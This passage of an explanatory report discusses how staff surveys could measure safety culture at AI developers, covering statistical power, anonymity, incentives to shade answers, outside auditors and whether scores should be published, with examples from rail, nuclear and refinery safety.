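| 0.22 | The same, before correction for unreliable questionnaires | 160 |
| 0.11 | The invented example of adjusting for resources | About 650 |

A study should plan for at least 160, because researchers can't correct engineers' answers for unreliability before collecting them. Testing whether climate adds anything beyond staffing and computing power could take several times as many.

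A study of nine companies would have only about a 9 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.24, so the test has to compare teams rather than companies.

Teams at the same company are not independent, though. They share executives, a release calendar and a standard for what counts as a required test. If teams from several companies go into one analysis, the number of independent teams they are worth is roughly:

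effective number = teams ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ_climate × ρ_outcome)

*m* is the number of teams per company, and each ρ is the share of variation that lies between companies, which is the ICC(1) from questionnaire testing. Suppose nine companies each supply 20 teams and both shares are 0.2. The 180 teams then provide about as much information as 102 independent ones. To reach 134, the companies would need to supply about 36 teams each, or 324 altogether.

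A better approach is to compare each team only with others at its own company. The analyst subtracts the company's average from every score and every outcome, so a company that is strict about tests cannot distort the result. This requires only about one extra team for each company after the first. But teams that worked on the same model may all have rushed to meet the same deadline, and the analyst also has to allow for that.

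Repeated surveys help a smaller company. A developer that follows 80 teams for four six-month periods has 320 results, but they are not independent, because a team's climate and habits change slowly. If a team's climate scores correlate at 0.7 from one period to the next and its outcomes at 0.5, then by the same formula the 320 results are equivalent to about 156 independent teams, close to the 160 required.

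Even a successful test of this kind would not allow a regulator to rank companies. Suppose teams at company A that score 4.0 miss 25 per cent of their tests, and those that score 4.5 miss 20 per cent. At company B, teams that score 3.0 miss 15 per cent, and those that score 3.5 miss 10 per cent. The survey works equally well inside both companies, but company A scores higher despite missing more tests, perhaps because company B's staff expect more of their employer. A regulator who inspected the company with the lower average score would choose company B, even though company A misses more tests.

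### A two-year study

An evaluation in the US rail industry combined these kinds of evidence. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, sponsored the evaluation to study its Confidential Close Call Reporting System, through which workers report near misses without fear of discipline. At one unnamed railway, evaluators used a safety culture survey, interviews, and records of derailments and other incidents caused by human error. The number of cars moved between incidents rose by 31 per cent, or about 24 per cent fewer incidents per car moved. According to the FRA, the full evaluation had baseline, midterm and final stages at pilot sites on four railways.

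The evaluators were testing a reporting system, so the result does not show that survey scores predict derailments. The 31 per cent figure also comes from a single site halfway through the study. An AI developer could still copy the main features of the design, including a measure that adjusts for how much work people did.

A developer could run its study in this order:

1. Before the first survey, researchers write an analysis plan and leave a dated copy with someone outside the company.
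2. Staff complete the survey, and the company records each team's headcount, computing power and testing time.
3. For the next six months, people who have not seen the scores record completed tests, overdue fixes and security lapses.
4. The researchers repeat the second and third steps until they have four six-month periods.
5. They carry out the planned analysis and publish the result, whatever it is.

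The analysis plan has to specify one main outcome. Testing six outcomes against eight survey dimensions would mean 48 comparisons in each period, or 192 over two years, and chance alone would make nine or ten of them significant. The plan should also specify how many answers a team needs to receive a score, and list the earlier outcomes and resources the analyst will adjust for.

It should also say what result would count as failure. If the correlation across 160 independent teams were zero, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.16 to 0.16. The researchers could then reasonably conclude that the survey predicts missed tests less well than older surveys predict injuries.

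Acting on the survey results can make the survey look like a poor predictor. If managers see in January that a team has a low score and help it, the team may miss no tests by June, and the low score will look like a false alarm. To avoid this, the researchers could share company-wide results immediately and withhold team scores until the six months are over. Withholding scores is hard to justify if the answers reveal an immediate danger, so the plan needs an exception for those cases, and the analyst should record each time it is used.

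### Reasons to shade an answer

Many AI teams are small enough for a manager to guess who said what. Companies often hide results for groups below a minimum size, but subtraction can still reveal one person's answer. Suppose a department of 12 averages 3.50 on a question, so its answers add up to 42. If a report also shows that the 11 people in one team average 3.73, their answers add up to 41, and the one person outside the team must have answered 1. Whoever runs the survey has to check every combination of published averages, and should ask for job title or length of service only if the analysis needs them.

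Written comments carry an even greater risk of identifying respondents. A colleague may recognise someone's phrasing, and AI developers have better tools than most employers for matching writing styles. The outside researchers could keep the original comments and give the developer only summaries.

The two-year study compares teams, so it does not need to identify individuals. Each person could draw a single-use code at random from their team's batch. The code would prevent anyone from answering twice and show which team an answer came from, but not which member gave it. This is better than promising confidentiality, where someone holds a list of names and promises not to share it.

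AI staff have a financial reason to answer cautiously that few roofers have. In a June 2024 open letter quoted by the California Assembly, AI company employees wrote that the companies have strong "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Employees with shares have a similar incentive. Someone with $2 million in equity would lose $20,000 if a bad survey result reduced the company's value by 1 per cent. Staff also worry about their next job, and there are few employers at the frontier.

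Loyalty to the company's mission could raise scores too. An engineer who believes that every rival would be more reckless may worry that a low score would help those rivals. An engineer who wants the whole industry to slow down could instead give low ratings to a manager who handles safety well. Questions about specific events limit both effects, because respondents would have to lie outright to claim that the company delayed a launch when it did not.

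Researchers can estimate how much people are hiding with a list experiment. Half of the staff, chosen at random, see four harmless statements and say how many are true, without saying which. The other half see the same four plus "I have seen my team skip a required safety test without recording it". If the first half averages 2.1 and the second 2.4, about 30 per cent of staff have seen this happen. If only 12 per cent admit it when asked directly, the direct question misses more than half of them. With 400 people in each half and a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so the method can check candour across a whole company but not within a single team.

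### Low response and the fear of leaks

Only 22 per cent of the American plumbers returned their questionnaire, compared with 72 per cent of the workforce at BP's refineries. An independent panel ran the BP survey, which may have encouraged people to answer, but the recent explosion may have too. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how much having outsiders run a survey helps.

Requiring a minimum response rate from each team, such as 60 per cent, may exclude the teams that matter most, because people who fear their manager may not respond. The analyst should report the results with and without the teams below the threshold, and test whether the response rate itself predicts missed tests, since it could be more informative than the answers where people distrust the survey.

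Companies also fear leaks, since a survey in which 40 per cent of engineers report skipped tests would interest rivals, journalists and prosecutors. Xinhua reports that California served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September 2026 and sued it in November. A lawyer might well advise a company not to ask questions whose answers could end up in court. SB 53 keeps incident reports and certain employee reports out of public records, but it doesn't protect staff surveys in the same way. Lawmakers could extend that protection to raw survey answers while still letting investigators establish the incidents from other evidence.

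Most American railways have not joined the near-miss system, despite its confidentiality. GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022) found that 23 of nearly 800 railways took part, and that the rest employed about 77 per cent of eligible workers. A voluntary survey of AI developers could have the same gap in participation, and companies with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to decline.

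### Who should run the survey

A company's own personnel department is the cheapest choice to run the survey and probably the worst, because it also handles dismissals. An outside firm is better, though it may be reluctant to report bad results if it wants to be hired again. University researchers have less to lose by reporting bad results, provided their contract lets them publish them.

Staff may also answer more honestly if management and worker representatives both back the survey. Workers at Union Pacific's North Platte site learned from the covering letter to the Federal Railroad Administration's *C3RS Evaluation Survey* that the regulator, two unions and management were testing the near-miss reporting system together, and that a team including a government research centre would assess it. Staff at an AI developer without a union could elect a small panel to approve the questions and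 privacy rules.

A regulator can also assess safety culture itself. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) spent 60 days assessing BNSF in late 2023 and another 60 assessing CSX in early 2024. It published the results under the companies' names in the *BNSF Railway Safety Culture Assessment Report* (2024) and the *CSX Safety Culture Assessment Report* (2025). Neither report covers what the company did afterwards, although the FRA said it would monitor progress.

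Because the BNSF survey was published, others could use it. BLET, a train drivers' union, responded by saying that low-level managers intimidate workers into unsafe practices whatever company policy is, and urged BNSF to join the near-miss system. The union has its own interests in a dispute with management, but it could hardly have made this argument if the report had been confidential.

Six American companies have agreed to hire outside auditors, who should not rely on a survey alone. If staff say that their teams never skip required tests, the auditor could pick 20 due tests at random and look for the results. If 10 per cent of tests were missing, this check would find at least one gap about 88 times in 100. Interviews can then explain the gap, as long as the auditor chooses whom to interview. An engineer may say that the test was broken, that the team lead told her to skip it, or that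 nobody knew it was due, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

### Public scores, pay and compliance

Once something depends on a score, people have a reason to change the score. Suppose a manager earns a bonus if her team of ten averages 4.0 on a question, and it currently averages 3.7. If three people raise their answers from 3 to 4, she gets the bonus without the team running any extra tests. She could encourage this without threatening anyone, by mentioning in a meeting how much the result matters to her.

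Rewarding low incident counts is no safer. Some of the plumbers hid injuries to keep a bonus. If a hospital ward has 200 harmful events a year and reports 2 per cent of them, it files four reports. It could halve its official rate of harm by filing two fewer.

Compliance rules can have the same effect. The EU code's example of a healthy risk culture is a survey that finds staff comfortable raising concerns. A company that asks hard questions and gets worrying answers therefore looks worse than one that asks easy questions. A regulator could avoid this by asking companies how they dealt with their worst results instead of setting a target score.

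The American nuclear industry has tried a compromise between publishing plants' grades and keeping them confidential. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, it set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams to watch the work at each plant and grade it. Plant staff have less control over what these teams observe than over their own survey answers. The public does not see the grades, but chief executives of other nuclear companies do, and the industry's insurer uses them to set premiums. American plants became much more reliable over the following decades, but regulation also tightened and equipment improved, so it is impossible to say how much the grades contributed.

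The argument for public scores is that outsiders bear most of the risk from AI models and have little other information about how companies treat safety. A published score could influence where engineers work, and a company could not hide a bad result. The alleged gap between 80 incidents and 27 is a reason to doubt that companies will volunteer such information.

The case for keeping scores confidential is stronger while the survey is unproven. Staff who own shares would have more reason to flatter their employer if the scores were public, and readers would rank companies on scores that nobody has shown to be comparable. A survey that predicted missed tests while scores were confidential might stop doing so once they became public, so researchers would have to validate it again.

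Companies could still publish the questions, the response rate, who ran the survey and what changed because of it, without publishing scores. The board, the outside auditor and the regulator could see results for each team large enough to keep its members' answers anonymous. If a company publicly claimed that its staff felt free to raise concerns, the auditor could check the claim against those results.
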